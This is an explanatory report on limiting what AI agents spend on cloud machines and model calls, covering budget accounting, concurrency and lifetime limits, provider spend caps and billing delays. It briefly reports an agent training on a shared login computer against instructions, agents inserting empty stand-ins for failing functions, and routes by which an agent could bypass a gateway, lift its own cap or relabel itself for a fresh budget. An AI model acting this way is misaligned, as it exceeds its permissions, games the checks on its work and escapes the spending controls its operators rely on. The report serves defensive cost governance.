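Refunds are riskier when machines communicate over a network. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a budget for two paid actions, divided equally between workers A and B. B uses its action. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the program in charge treats A as failed and returns A's action to the budget, and B uses it. Then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have taken three paid actions on a budget for two.

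As with a reservation for a single agent's call, the safe response to a lost reply is to refund nothing. In Zhu and Wang's system, the accounts always satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Quarantined money is money that an action may already have spent. In the example, the unit for B's first action is committed and the unit for A's is quarantined, so nothing is available and the system refuses B's second action. If A's payment goes through, its unit becomes committed. If there is proof that the payment never took effect and never will, the unit becomes available again. If nobody can find out whether the payment took effect, the system writes the unit off as forfeited.

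Agents can also overspend if they get money from more than one source. Suppose two agents ask the same reviewer to check their work, and each passes on a reference to the same $5. The reviewer has $5 to spend, not $10. Zhu and Wang's system tracks where each part of the budget came from to avoid counting the same $5 twice.

A network failure can prevent a central service from safely sharing one budget between data centres. Suppose two data centres lose contact when $1 of shared money remains. Neither can tell whether the other has spent it. Letting both spend the dollar could put the total over budget, but blocking both would stop work. Zhu and Wang prove that the same unassigned money can't remain safely available on both sides. But a data centre can keep spending money that was assigned to it alone before the failure.

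An operator could keep most of the budget in a central service and lend each machine a small allowance. If each of ten machines held $5, agents could keep working through a short outage of the central service, and at most $50 would be idle on the machines at any time.

Zhu and Wang tested their design with formal models and two programs they deliberately crashed, but not on a deployed fleet. Their guarantees hold only if every paid action goes through a gateway that enforces the rules. An agent with its own cloud key could bypass the gateway and spend money that never appears in these accounts.

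## Limits on the number of agents, jobs and machines

An agent can't start a machine unless the provider accepts the request, even if the agent bypasses the operator's budget service. The provider, or the scheduler of a shared cluster, can therefore limit the number of running machines without knowing what they will cost. That limit alone doesn't set a maximum bill.

### The most a fleet can spend

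Suppose at most *C* machines run at once and none costs more than *p* an hour. Over *H* hours, the fleet can spend at most

*C* × *p* × *H*.

Ten machines at $2 an hour each cost up to $20 an hour, which is $480 a day or $14,400 over 30 days. A concurrency limit of ten does not cap the total, which keeps growing with the hours of use until someone shuts the fleet down.

An operator can cap the total cost of a fleet's machines by limiting the number it may ever start, *N*, and the hours each one may exist, *T*. If each machine costs *p* per hour, the maximum is *N* × *p* × *T*. With 50 machines, a six-hour limit and a price of $2 per hour, the maximum is $600, even if nobody checks the fleet for a month.

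Both limits are necessary. If machines can run forever, ten forgotten ones will cost $14,400 over the month. If the number of starts is unlimited, a new machine can replace each one that expires, and the fleet continues to cost $20 an hour. Neither formula includes charges that don't depend on time, such as the DN42 agent's network traffic.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
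| Concurrency | The rate of spending | How long the spending lasts |
| Lifetime total | The number of starts | How much each start costs |
| Depth of delegation | The number of generations of agents | The size of each generation |
| Lifetime of each job | The cost of one forgotten machine | The number of machines |

OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, lets agents delegate down to depth 5 by default and lets each have five active children, according to its *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. A full tree would have 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 agents running at once, without any agent exceeding its own limit. At depth 2 the maximum is 31. As with budgets, one counter for the whole tree would be safer than a separate limit for each agent.

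### Claude Code's limits on agents

Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which are scripts that Claude writes to run many subagents, have limits on both the total number of agents per run and the number running at once. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a maximum of 1,000 agents per run, a limit meant to prevent runaway loops. By default, up to 16 can run at once, which limits the load on the user's computer. Users of recent versions can set this second limit anywhere from 1 to 256.

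Suppose each agent costs $3 and takes ten minutes. With 16 running at once, a runaway workflow spends $288 an hour and takes ten and a half hours to reach 1,000 agents and $3,000. With 256 at once, it takes 40 minutes. The maximum bill is the same, but the user has much less time to notice the problem.

The bill still depends on how much each agent does. If all 1,000 agents ran the uncached 100-step loop from the earlier example, the input tokens alone would cost $43,600. Claude Code also restarts a stalled agent up to five times, and the tokens from the abandoned attempts still count toward the bill.

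A single call in the script can list up to 4,096 tasks. Claude Code rejects a longer list with an error, because shortening it would drop work without warning. But the lifetime limit is 1,000 agents, so a script that lists 4,096 tasks and needs one agent for each would presumably spend $3,000 on the first 1,000 and then fail. It would be cheaper to compare the length of the list with the lifetime limit before starting.

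Claude Code also has two softer controls. It shows a warning when a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or seems likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the run continues. Claude also receives a target size, which on most plans is fewer than ten agents by default. Anthropic describes this target as advice and says a prompt can override it.

Subagents that Claude starts directly, without a workflow, follow different rules. In June 2026, Anthropic first allowed subagents to start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. In July, it turned this nesting off by default and added a limit of 20 subagents at once, so that one message couldn't start an unlimited number. It also extended the optional dollar cap on a run to its subagents, so that reaching the cap blocks new ones and stops those in the background. In August, it removed a limit of 200 subagents per session, which had caused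 long sessions to refuse new ones. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* now lists defaults of three levels of nesting and 20 subagents at once, with no limit on the total.

Removing the 200-subagent limit helps people with long projects, but it also removed a limit on how much a runaway session can spend. If each subagent costs $3, the old limit would have stopped such a session at $600. If each takes ten minutes and 20 run at once, the session can now spend $360 an hour, or $23,760 between 3 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, unless it reaches a dollar cap or a plan's usage limit.

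The limit of 20 also has gaps. Claude Code refuses to start a 21st subagent and tells Claude not to retry, but it doesn't check the limit when Claude resumes a subagent that had finished. The ultracode setting, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, turns off both the limit of 20 and the large-workflow warning. The maximum of 1,000 agents still applies to each workflow, but one request can lead to several workflows in a row.

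### The Bun port

Bun, which Anthropic acquired in December 2025, runs and builds JavaScript applications. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude Code to move its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust. He ran about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days in May. In a typical loop, one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections.

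At the peak, Sumner ran four workflows at once with 16 agents in each, or about 64 agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* mentions hundreds of agents working in parallel on the port. Sumner's number is probably more accurate for the agents running at once, while hundreds or more may have started over the whole project. A limit of 16 agents per workflow doesn't cap the total when a user starts several workflows.

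Before the new code was ready to merge, the port used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion tokens read from the cache. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at API prices. The token counts fit that total if the model cost $10 per million uncached input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $1 per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, cache reads would have cost $72,000, more than either uncached input or output.

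The average was $15,000 a day, or $625 an hour. A concurrency limit of 64 would have allowed the same spending again over the next 11 days. The spending ended because the work was finished, and Sumner's supervision kept it useful until then. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and had Claude change the loops when something went wrong. At one stage, agents were putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Without him, the workflows could have kept spending hundreds of dollars an hour on that.

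Sumner estimates that three engineers would have taken about a year to do the same work, so $165,000 may have been a good price. But he works for Anthropic and used one of its models before release.

The rented machine's disk was too small for every agent to have a separate copy of the code, and one slow search could freeze the machine for minutes. Some of Bun's tests start thousands of processes, so Sumner used the operating system to cap their memory and processor use. He writes that this needed stronger isolation than a polite request could provide. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

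### When a job would exceed the limit

Limits on cloud jobs differ in what they do with the excess. Some refuse it, and others make it wait in a queue.

| Control | What it counts | What happens to excess work | What happens if an agent keeps resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider quota | Processors or GPUs in use, usually in one region | The provider refuses the request | Every attempt fails until capacity is free, but another region may accept it |
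| AWS Batch maximum | Processors in one pool of machines | The job waits | Every copy waits, then runs |
| Slurm limit on running jobs | A user's or group's running jobs | The job waits | Every copy waits, then runs |
| Slurm limit on submitted jobs | Running and waiting jobs together | Slurm refuses the job | The number of waiting copies stops growing |
| Kubernetes ResourceQuota | Resources in one section of a cluster | Kubernetes refuses the container | See below |
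| Kueue quota | Resources assigned to a queue | The job waits | Every copy waits, then runs |

AWS Batch starts machines for queued jobs and removes them afterwards. In some configurations, AWS can exceed the service's maximum by one machine. Many research clusters use Slurm to share out their computers. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines, and Kueue adds a queue to it.

When a ResourceQuota is full, Kubernetes returns an error at once if an agent requests a container directly. If the agent instead submits a Job, which is a request for Kubernetes to create the containers itself, Kubernetes accepts the Job but repeatedly fails to create them. If the agent concludes from the delay that something went wrong and submits another Job, both may run once the quota has room.

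Kueue holds a whole job until it fits within the quota. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a cluster where Kueue has separate quotas for whole GPUs, slices of GPUs and machines without GPUs, so the operator can restrict expensive hardware without delaying jobs that need only CPUs. Priority classes determine whether training or evaluation jobs go first.

Queues are risky when an agent treats a delay as a failure. Suppose a $5 training job has to wait five hours, and the agent submits another copy every ten minutes without cancelling the earlier ones. By the time the first copy starts, the agent has submitted 30, which will cost $150. A limit on running jobs only spreads this cost over a longer period. A limit of four submitted jobs would keep the cost of jobs submitted during the wait to $20.

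Refused requests cost nothing, so even 64 nested retries against a quota don't add to the bill. The risk is that the agent will find another region with unused quota. A quota of 64 processors in each of ten regions allows 640 in total.

If the operator wants the jobs that exceed a limit, queueing them is usually better than refusing them, because none are lost. Refusing them is better if a fault created them, because a queue would eventually run them all.

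*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents use a large Slurm cluster at Harvard. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, users running coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours, about three times as many GPU-hours per person as other users. Agents may not account for all of this difference, since people with heavy workloads may be more likely to use them.

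Agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people, and usually submitted a replacement. Cancelling first avoids paying for duplicates, but the replacement may start further back in the queue. A third of agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9% of people's, so a limit on the number of jobs would restrict agents more than their costs justify, and a limit on processors or GPUs would track spending more closely.

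The agents also queried the scheduler 3.18 times per job, compared with 1.87 times for people, and some did so in a tight loop. A loop in a shell script uses almost no tokens but slows the scheduler for everyone. If the model checks the job itself, it has to re-read its history each time, which uses tokens. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) avoids both problems by ending its turn after submitting a job, so it uses no tokens while the job waits or runs.

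Its site's per-user limit allowed that agent at most two GPUs per job. But Slurm's limits apply only to work that goes through Slurm. Despite an instruction not to, the agent once started training on the cluster's login computer, which users share for editing files and submitting jobs. The researchers then added a script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job.

Making work wait can improve results as well as slow spending. *AOS-Bench* (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3, running in Claude Code, heavy workloads and a fixed amount of memory. When all the tasks arrived together, the system exceeded its memory in 7 of 15 trials and the success rate was 29.9%. When they arrived gradually, it exceeded its memory in 2 of 15 trials and the success rate was 44.4%. With so few trials, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the agent clearly couldn't be relied on to take only as much work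 as the machine could hold.

*HiveMind* (2026) limits how many model calls can be active at once. A program between the agents and the model vendor admits a call if fewer than *C*<sub>max</sub> are active, and otherwise holds it until an active call finishes. Held calls don't return an error, so the agents have no reason to retry.

### Forbidding large machines

Even a small fleet can be expensive if the agent can choose any machine type, so an operator may also want to cap *p* in the formula with a list of permitted types.

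On AWS, a company can restrict which machines its agents launch with a service control policy (SCP), a rule that applies to the member accounts in its organisation. Nobody in those accounts can override it, including administrators. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant cited by InfoQ, recommends using SCPs to block expensive families of machines, and suggests giving each agent workload a separate account so that the rule doesn't affect anyone else.

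An SCP limiting machines to two processors would have blocked all five of the DN42 agent's original machines, which had 48 processors each. By default, AWS deletes the rest of a new CloudFormation stack if part of it fails, so it would also have deleted the load balancers in the same template.

The agent might then have tried smaller machines. Within a machine family, AWS charges roughly in proportion to the number of processors, so 120 two-processor machines would have cost about as much as the original five, or $260 a day. A quota of eight processors would have limited the agent to four two-processor machines, at about $9 a day.

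That quota would also have blocked the 48-processor machines without an SCP. The SCP is more useful when other work in the account needs a high quota. It also applies in every region, whereas the quota is set per region, so the agent could have used another eight processors in each region it tried.

SCPs don't restrict the organisation's main account, and a person with a single AWS account has no member accounts to apply them to. They can instead put the same condition in the permissions of the agent's key, but this only works if the key can't be used to change permissions. The DN42 operator had given the agent full access, so the agent could have removed such a condition.

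A rule about machine types doesn't cover other services. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its keys and used them to call Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, which didn't require them to start a machine. The equivalent protection would have been a rule allowing only the small model that the agency's application used, but the agency's keys gave access to all the models.

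If an operator can't block large machines, an alert when one starts is the next best option. AWS records a launch within minutes, well before the cost appears in the billing data. At the DN42 agent's average of $272 an hour, a response within ten minutes would have limited the cost to about $45.

### Shutting down idle machines

Operators can use the cloud provider's features to enforce a fixed lifetime, such as the email machine's six-hour deletion time. Google Cloud lets customers set a maximum running time for a virtual machine, after which Google stops or deletes it. On AWS, an operator can set a shutdown timer inside the machine and have AWS delete the machine when it shuts down, but an agent with administrator rights on the machine could cancel the timer.

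Idle shutdown instead stops a machine after a period of low activity. A 30-minute limit would have cut the cost of the email agent's idle weekend from $126 to $1. Deciding what counts as idle is difficult, because a GPU may do nothing for an hour while the processor prepares data, and a machine stuck in a useless loop looks busy. An operator who uses idle shutdown still needs a fixed lifetime to stop machines stuck in loops.

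An idle-time limit that is too short also wastes money, because the operator pays for the time a machine takes to restart. A sensible rule is to keep an idle machine running for as long as a restart would take, then shut it down. For example, a $2-an-hour machine that takes five minutes to restart, at a cost of 17 cents, would wait five minutes. If the pause lasts longer than that, the wait and the restart together cost 33 cents. Under this rule, the operator never pays more than twice what they would have paid if they had known the length of the pause in advance.

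Agents have to choose whether to keep a machine running between jobs more often than people do, because they pause after jobs to read results and decide what to try next. *Firepool* (2026) describes LinkedIn's method of keeping some GPU containers ready during these pauses. In tests with jobs of fixed length, this made agents' loops 10.8 to 13 times faster than starting a new container for every job. In local tests and simulations, keeping containers ready only for about as long as the agents usually paused required half the capacity of a pool that was always on.

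Firepool also caps the number of GPUs of each type that the warm pool can hold. During bursts of work, jobs waited because of their quota, not because containers were slow to start. The cap therefore still controlled how much hardware the agents used, even with faster startup.

An agent can release its GPUs more safely if its work is stored elsewhere. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), agents release idle GPUs but keep their files and experiment history, and they request new GPUs when needed. If an agent needs human help, the system notifies the responsible team and pauses the task without holding any GPUs.

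These savings lower the bill only if the operator pays by use. On a cluster that a company owns or has reserved for the month, releasing an idle GPU lets someone else use it but doesn't reduce what the company pays.

### Research agents on a fixed cluster

SkyPilot is an open-source tool for launching jobs on different clouds and clusters. In a published experiment, its team gave Claude Code access to a fixed set of 16 GPUs and asked it to improve a program that trains a small language model. Each training run lasted a fixed five minutes. In eight hours the agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 produced valid results, and lowered the model's error score by 2.87%.

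The agent used 13 H100 GPUs at about $2 an hour and 3 of the faster H200s at about $2.30. The formula gives

13 × $2 × 8 + 3 × $2.30 × 8 ≈ $263.

The model calls cost about $9, so the total was under $300. A run budget that counted only tokens would have covered about 3% of the bill. If the agent had submitted twice as many experiments to the same GPUs in the same eight hours, the GPU cost wouldn't have changed, because the formula doesn't include the number of experiments.

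The agent kept to 16 GPUs because SkyPilot told it to, and the account mentions no limit that would have blocked a 17th. SkyPilot also lists shutting down idle clusters as one of the agent's tasks. If the agent had stopped on a Friday evening without shutting them down, 16 GPUs rented by the hour would have cost about $33 an hour, or $2,070 over a 63-hour weekend.

Other research systems control the GPUs outside the model. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives each worker one GPU, so adding a worker means adding a GPU. In *AlphaLab* (2026), ordinary software tracks free GPUs and submits the Slurm jobs. A worker repairing a failed experiment gets at most two attempts, which prevents endless resubmission.

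In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in which four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with one eight-GPU machine, trained a small language model for 104 hours. Together the agents ran 500 jobs and brought the model to about the level of the version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

With 32 GPUs for 104 hours, the agents could use at most 3,328 GPU-hours. The whole project cost about $12,000 including model calls, so the GPUs cost no more than about $3.60 an hour each. The operator decided how long the project would run, so the agents controlled neither *C* nor *H*.

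Earlier versions of Athanor required approval for every experiment, and Zhou and colleagues found that this and other restrictions hindered stronger agents more than they helped. Approval wouldn't have reduced the GPU bill either, because the cluster was fixed and its 32 GPUs cost the same however well the agents used them.

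## Account spending caps and the delay in billing data

Quotas and lists of permitted machines cover only the resources that an operator thought to restrict. An account cap limits total spending, so in principle it covers model calls, machines, storage and network traffic together. But the provider has to meter the usage, price it and add it to the account's total before comparing the total with the cap, and an agent can keep spending in the meantime.

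### How far spending can pass a cap

Suppose an account has a cap of *B* and an agent's spending has just reached it. The provider blocks further work only after an enforcement delay *d*. If *r* is the agent's highest rate of spending during the delay, it can spend up to another *r* × *d*. When the block takes effect, the provider may still finish and charge for work it has already accepted, which costs *w*. Machines and disks that survive the block continue to cost *s* an hour for the *h* hours until somebody deletes them. Final spending is therefore at most

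*B* + *rd* + *w* + *sh*.

The DN42 agent spent an average of about $272 an hour, and at that rate it would have reached a $50 cap in 11 minutes. With a one-day delay in billing data, it could have spent another $6,528 before the block, for a total of $6,578. That is slightly more than the actual bill, because the operator shut the agent down after about a day. If the block refused only new launches, the machines already running would have continued to cost money. The agent's hourly spending was probably higher towards the end, because it kept adding copies of its setup.

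At the accounting agent's rate of about $833 a minute, a ten-minute delay in billing data adds about $8,330 to the bill, whatever the cap. If the company had set a cap of $500 and about 42 calls at $3.33 each were still running when the block took effect, the total would have been about $8,970. A cap with a one-day delay would not have stopped any calls, since the agent made them all in less than an hour.

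When spending during the billing delay (*rd*) is much larger than the cap (*B*), lowering the cap saves little. Halving the DN42 agent's $50 cap would have saved $25, while halving the one-day delay would have saved $3,264. Operators usually can't change how fast a provider processes its billing data, but they can limit the spending rate (*r*) with a quota or a concurrency limit. Ten machines at $2 an hour cost at most $480 a day. An operator who can afford to lose $1,000 could set a cap of $520 on that fleet and accept a one-day delay, provided that the block also stops the machines.

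### AWS Budgets

AWS Budgets tracks an account's costs against an amount the customer chooses. AWS says it updates the billing data at least once a day and the budgets up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. It warns that costs may pass a threshold before the customer receives a notification.

InfoQ reports that billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. If a charge takes that long to appear and just misses a budget update, another 12 hours may pass before AWS compares it with the budget. In those 36 hours, the DN42 agent could have spent $9,792.

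The notifications are soft limits with some gaps. AWS sends an alert about actual costs only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the threshold. If an operator gets a $100 alert on the 4th of the month and fixes the problem, a second runaway agent on the 20th won't trigger that alert again. Forecast-based alerts can come earlier, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so they don't protect a new account.

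A customer can also attach an action to a budget. One common action applies a permission policy that blocks requests for new resources, but this doesn't shut down machines an agent has already started. Another stops chosen machines, but they may not stay stopped, because AWS's Auto Scaling service, which keeps a group of machines at a set size, restarts them or launches replacements. AWS advises pairing the shutdown with another action that removes Auto Scaling's permission to launch machines.

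Model calls need a different policy. *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, an article on AWS's community site re:Post, describes one for teams that use Claude Code through Bedrock. When a team's actual spending reaches 100% of its budget, AWS Budgets sends a message that starts a short program. The program blocks all model calls by attaching a deny rule to the team's role (the identity under which its requests run). An explicit denial overrides any permission the team has, so the block is reliable once it is in place.

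This control stops usage only after the billing data arrives, though the article calls it a hard spend control that stops usage at the cap. The article's notes mention the delay and recommend setting the limit a little low. The right margin depends on *r*. A margin of $50 is plenty for a team that spends $5 a day, but a runaway agent could use it up in minutes. The denial also applies to only one role, so it wouldn't stop an agent that had a key belonging to another identity.

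A faster source of data shortens the delay. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes two versions of a similar system. One reads exact billing data, costs about $3.50 a month to run and lags by about an hour, although AWS promises only daily updates. The other estimates spending from logs of model calls in near real time and costs about $15.50 a month. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 an hour, so the extra $12 a month is easy to justify.

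Customers of the data platform Snowflake face a similar choice. According to Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025), they can refresh their budgets every hour, but this increases the computing cost of the budget itself.

### The stolen keys

The three-person agency whose stolen keys led to a $14,000 charge in one day normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. InfoQ bases its account on a LinkedIn post by Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant.

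The agency had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, using existing access keys stored on a virtual machine. The keys were static, so they worked until someone revoked them, and the attackers extracted them from the machine. The agency had planned to use only Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and expected a bill of less than $100. But the keys gave full access to Bedrock, and in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that customers used to switch on individual models, so every model was available by default.

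This case matters for agents, although no agent misbehaved, because a program in a loop can spend as fast as a thief with the same kind of key. To make money from a stolen key, thieves used to have to set up rented machines and mine cryptocurrency on them. With Bedrock, they can resell the model calls immediately.

The attackers spent an average of $583 an hour, so they would have passed a $100 budget in about ten minutes. A budget action that ran a day later would have saved the agency nothing. InfoQ cites a practitioner who said that a burst like this can run for hours before a budget action takes effect.

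Anomaly detection can warn of unusual spending without a fixed threshold. In August 2026, AWS extended its Cost Anomaly Detection to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude (AWS, 2026). It alerts the customer when spending on a model changes unexpectedly and breaks the change down by account, region and type of usage. InfoQ recommends monitoring Bedrock separately, because a jump in one service may look small beside a large company's total bill. A jump of this size would stand out anyway in an account that normally pays $15, but the alert still can't be sent until the cost data arrives.

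### Alerts on launches and model calls

An operator can get an earlier warning by monitoring requests instead of costs. AWS's CloudTrail service, which produces the launch records described earlier, logs both launches and model calls within minutes. InfoQ recommends setting alerts on three kinds of request before giving an agent any credentials: RunInstances, which launches virtual machines; CreateStack, which creates a CloudFormation stack; and InvokeModel, which calls a model on Bedrock.

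An alert on CreateStack would have suited the DN42 case well, because the agent kept creating duplicate stacks and each one would have triggered a new alert. The agency could have set an alert on any call to a model other than Haiku. If it had then revoked the keys within ten minutes, the attackers would have spent about $97.

A request doesn't include its price, however, so the operator has to decide in advance which requests look expensive. This is fairly easy for a machine with 48 processors, but harder for model calls, because a working application makes them all day and a call with 800,000 input tokens counts the same as one with 800. In the accounting agent's case, each call might have looked normal, and only the rate of more than 250 a minute would have stood out. To catch that kind of failure, an alert has to count calls over time, and the operator needs to know the normal rate.

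These alerts are also soft limits unless something acts on them automatically. An operator could have an alert start the program from the re:Post recipe, so that a suspicious request leads to a denial within minutes, even when no one is awake. A false alarm would then block legitimate work, so this is safer for rare events, such as a request for a very large machine, than for ordinary model calls.

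The table shows how much extra each of the three cases could cost during different delays, at its average rate.

| Delay | DN42 agent ($272 an hour) | Stolen keys ($583 an hour) | Accounting agent ($833 a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $6,528 | $14,000 | $1.2 million |
| 8 hours | $2,176 | $4,667 | $400,000 |
| 1 hour | $272 | $583 | $50,000 |
| 10 minutes | $45 | $97 | $8,330 |
| 30 seconds | $2 | $5 | $417 |

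The larger figures for the accounting agent are theoretical, since it ran for less than an hour. But they show that a ten-minute delay, which would have made the first two cases minor, is far too long for an agent that spends this fast.

### AWS's limit on a whole project

In September 2026, AWS began offering new customers a spending limit that automatically stops work. Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) explains that each new account starts as a project, in which a coding agent can create resources and set up the permissions between them. On a paid plan, the owner sets a monthly spend limit for each project, starting at $20. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project until the owner raises the limit.

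Unlike a budget action that blocks new launches, this stops all the project's resources, including machines that are already running. It therefore removes most of the *sh* term from the bound. AWS keeps the project's data at first, but permanently deletes it if the owner takes no action for 90 days.

The minimum can be higher than $20. AWS conservatively estimates the likely bill from the project's spending this month and last month and from what is running now. It refuses any limit below that estimate, so that normal variation in spending doesn't trigger the limit. An owner who discovers that an agent has left twenty machines running therefore has to shut some of them down before setting a $20 limit.

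Owners can also turn on three early controls. AWS can block new resources about seven days before it expects the project to reach its limit, pause idle resources at about five days, and pause the most expensive ones at about four days. These controls suit spending that rises slowly. The DN42 agent would have gone from no spending to a $50 limit in 11 minutes, too quickly for a week-ahead forecast.

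The idle control is also too slow to catch a forgotten machine. AWS counts an ordinary virtual machine as idle only if, over the last 14 days, its processor use stayed below 5% and it sent and received less than 5 megabytes a day. The email agent's machine wouldn't qualify because it sat idle for only 63 hours.

It isn't clear how quickly the project limit takes effect. AWS classes it as a type of AWS Budgets, which suggests that it could depend on the same delayed billing data, yet AWS also describes it as the most the customer will pay. Both may be true, because AWS seems not to charge for at least some of the usage over the limit unless the owner reactivates the project the same month. In that case, the new limit has to cover the month's spending so far plus "any usage that was not charged". The project limit would therefore be a better guarantee for the customer than a faster cap that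 bills every overage, though most existing AWS customers can't use it yet.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud put its own spend caps into public preview on 28 July 2026. In *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Nambi (2026), a product manager at Google, says that for AI services the caps trigger within minutes of spending reaching the threshold, but gives no measurements. If a cap takes ten minutes to trigger, the stolen-key attackers would have spent about $97 beyond it, and the accounting agent $8,330.

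Google gets this speed by estimating costs from usage and list prices instead of waiting for the final bill, which can take more than 24 hours. The estimate leaves out discounts and credits, so the cap tends to trigger early. For a customer with a 20% discount, a $100 cap takes effect at about $80 of real spending. Where Google has no quick estimate for a service, it uses actual costs, and enforcement is as slow as the billing data. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford, because they still pay for any overshoot.

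Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. Four services are eligible:

- the Gemini API, which gives access to Google's models
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI
- Cloud Run, which runs containers
- Cloud Run functions, which run short programs on request

Compute Engine isn't on the list, so a cap doesn't apply to the create_instance tool described earlier. If a project has a $100 cap on each of the four services, an agent could spend $400 on them and still rent as many virtual machines as its quota allows. A customer can't set one cap for several services or for a whole organisation, so the limits add up as they do for agents with separate budgets.

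When a cap takes effect, Google refuses new requests to that service but completes and charges for those already under way. It deletes nothing, and persistent resources such as machines and storage stay active and keep incurring charges. The cap is therefore safer for the customer's data than AWS's project limit, but the *sh* term still applies.

Nambi's announcement says that once the cap triggers, the block stays until someone lifts it, but Google's current rules lift it automatically at the start of the next month. If a looping agent reaches a $100 cap on the 29th and nobody fixes it, the loop can resume on the 1st and spend another $100. An owner can also lift the block by hand, for example to finish an urgent job, but if they forget to raise the cap amount, they have no cap for the rest of the month.

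An agent with permission to configure spend caps could lift its own. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes the project's caps, which restores service if a cap is in force at the time. So the agent's credentials should allow neither action.

### Caps at the model vendors

One of OpenAI's spending limits changed from hard to soft without any action by customers. In May 2024, OpenAI began letting customers divide their work into projects with separate monthly budgets. *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects* (Willison, 2024) quoted the text beside the setting, which said that once a project passed its limit, "subsequent API requests will be rejected". Willison, a software developer, wrote that this finally made it possible to publish an experimental demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

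Later, a customer with dozens of projects reported in *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that this no longer worked. The customer described setting a $1 limit on a test project and going past it. OpenAI sent a warning email but kept accepting requests. According to the customer, OpenAI support then confirmed that the limits were now only notifications and that the documentation was wrong. The evidence is one customer's word, though the $1 test is simple and another participant in the thread also treated budgets as soft limits.

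Anyone who had published a demo relying on the original promise was exposed without knowing it. The customer found the problem only by testing, and the same test is worth repeating for any cap, since it costs little more than a dollar.

OpenAI has since brought hard limits back. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a monthly limit for a project or an organisation, with a separate switch to enforce it. If the switch is on, OpenAI rejects requests after the limit is reached until the next month or until someone raises or removes the limit; otherwise, requests continue. OpenAI says recorded spending can slightly exceed an enforced limit, because it may process a small amount of extra usage while the block spreads through its systems. It gives no figure for the delay or the amount.

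The rejected requests return error 429, the code that web services also use for "too many requests". Many programs respond to a 429 by waiting and trying again, which works when a rate limit resets in a minute but is pointless when the budget won't reset for three weeks. OpenAI doesn't charge for the retries, but the agent may be paying for a rented machine while it waits. OpenAI includes a more specific code that distinguishes the two cases, so the agent's program should read that code and shut the machine down if the budget is exhausted.

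According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a request over a spend limit set by the customer usually returns error 400 instead, a code for invalid requests that most programs don't retry. The error message includes the time when access will resume. Requests from Claude Code may return a 429 with a time to wait, because Anthropic checks the Claude Code workspace separately.

Customers on Anthropic's Start, Build and Scale tiers have a monthly spending cap, which Anthropic says is partly meant to reduce unintentional overspending. A customer can set a lower limit, but not a higher one, for the organisation or a single workspace. A customer who sets no limit is still capped, although the cap may be far more than they want to lose. Operators who want software to adjust these limits must apply for early access, according to Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit*.

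Discounts affect Anthropic's caps as they do Google's. Claude Tag lets people ask Claude for work in a chat thread. Anthropic counts its usage at list price and applies any negotiated discount later, on the invoice. When the spending limit stops a task, Claude tells the person who requested it that it couldn't finish. This is more useful than an error code, because a person who gets no answer may ask again.

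### Gateways that price each request

An operator doesn't have to wait for billing data if all model calls pass through a gateway that calculates their cost. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, added dollar budgets to its AI Gateway in June 2026. When announcing them, Cloudflare (2026) gave the example of an automated job that uses 50 million tokens over a weekend on a shared key, so nobody can tell who spent the money.

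Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that the gateway compares recorded spending with every applicable budget before it forwards a request, and rejects the request if any budget is exhausted. After the model replies, the gateway multiplies the tokens used by the model's price and adds the result to recorded spending.

Recording the cost of a call only after the reply allows the race condition from the shared-budget example, and Cloudflare acknowledges that a burst can briefly exceed the limit. But the delay is roughly the length of one call rather than a day. If the accounting agent had about 42 calls under way at once, it would have exceeded the limit by about $140. A gateway could prevent this overspending by reserving the maximum cost of each call in advance.

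Cloudflare's customers can split a budget by model, provider or a label such as an agent's identifier. Each new label then gets its own full budget, as with Redpanda's default budget. Customers can cap the total by adding a second rule without a split, since the gateway applies both rules.

Cloudflare says its gateway trusts whatever label an application sends, so an agent that can choose its own label can start a new budget at any time by changing it. To prevent this, Cloudflare takes the identity from the login instead, and it can issue each agent its own credential for this purpose.

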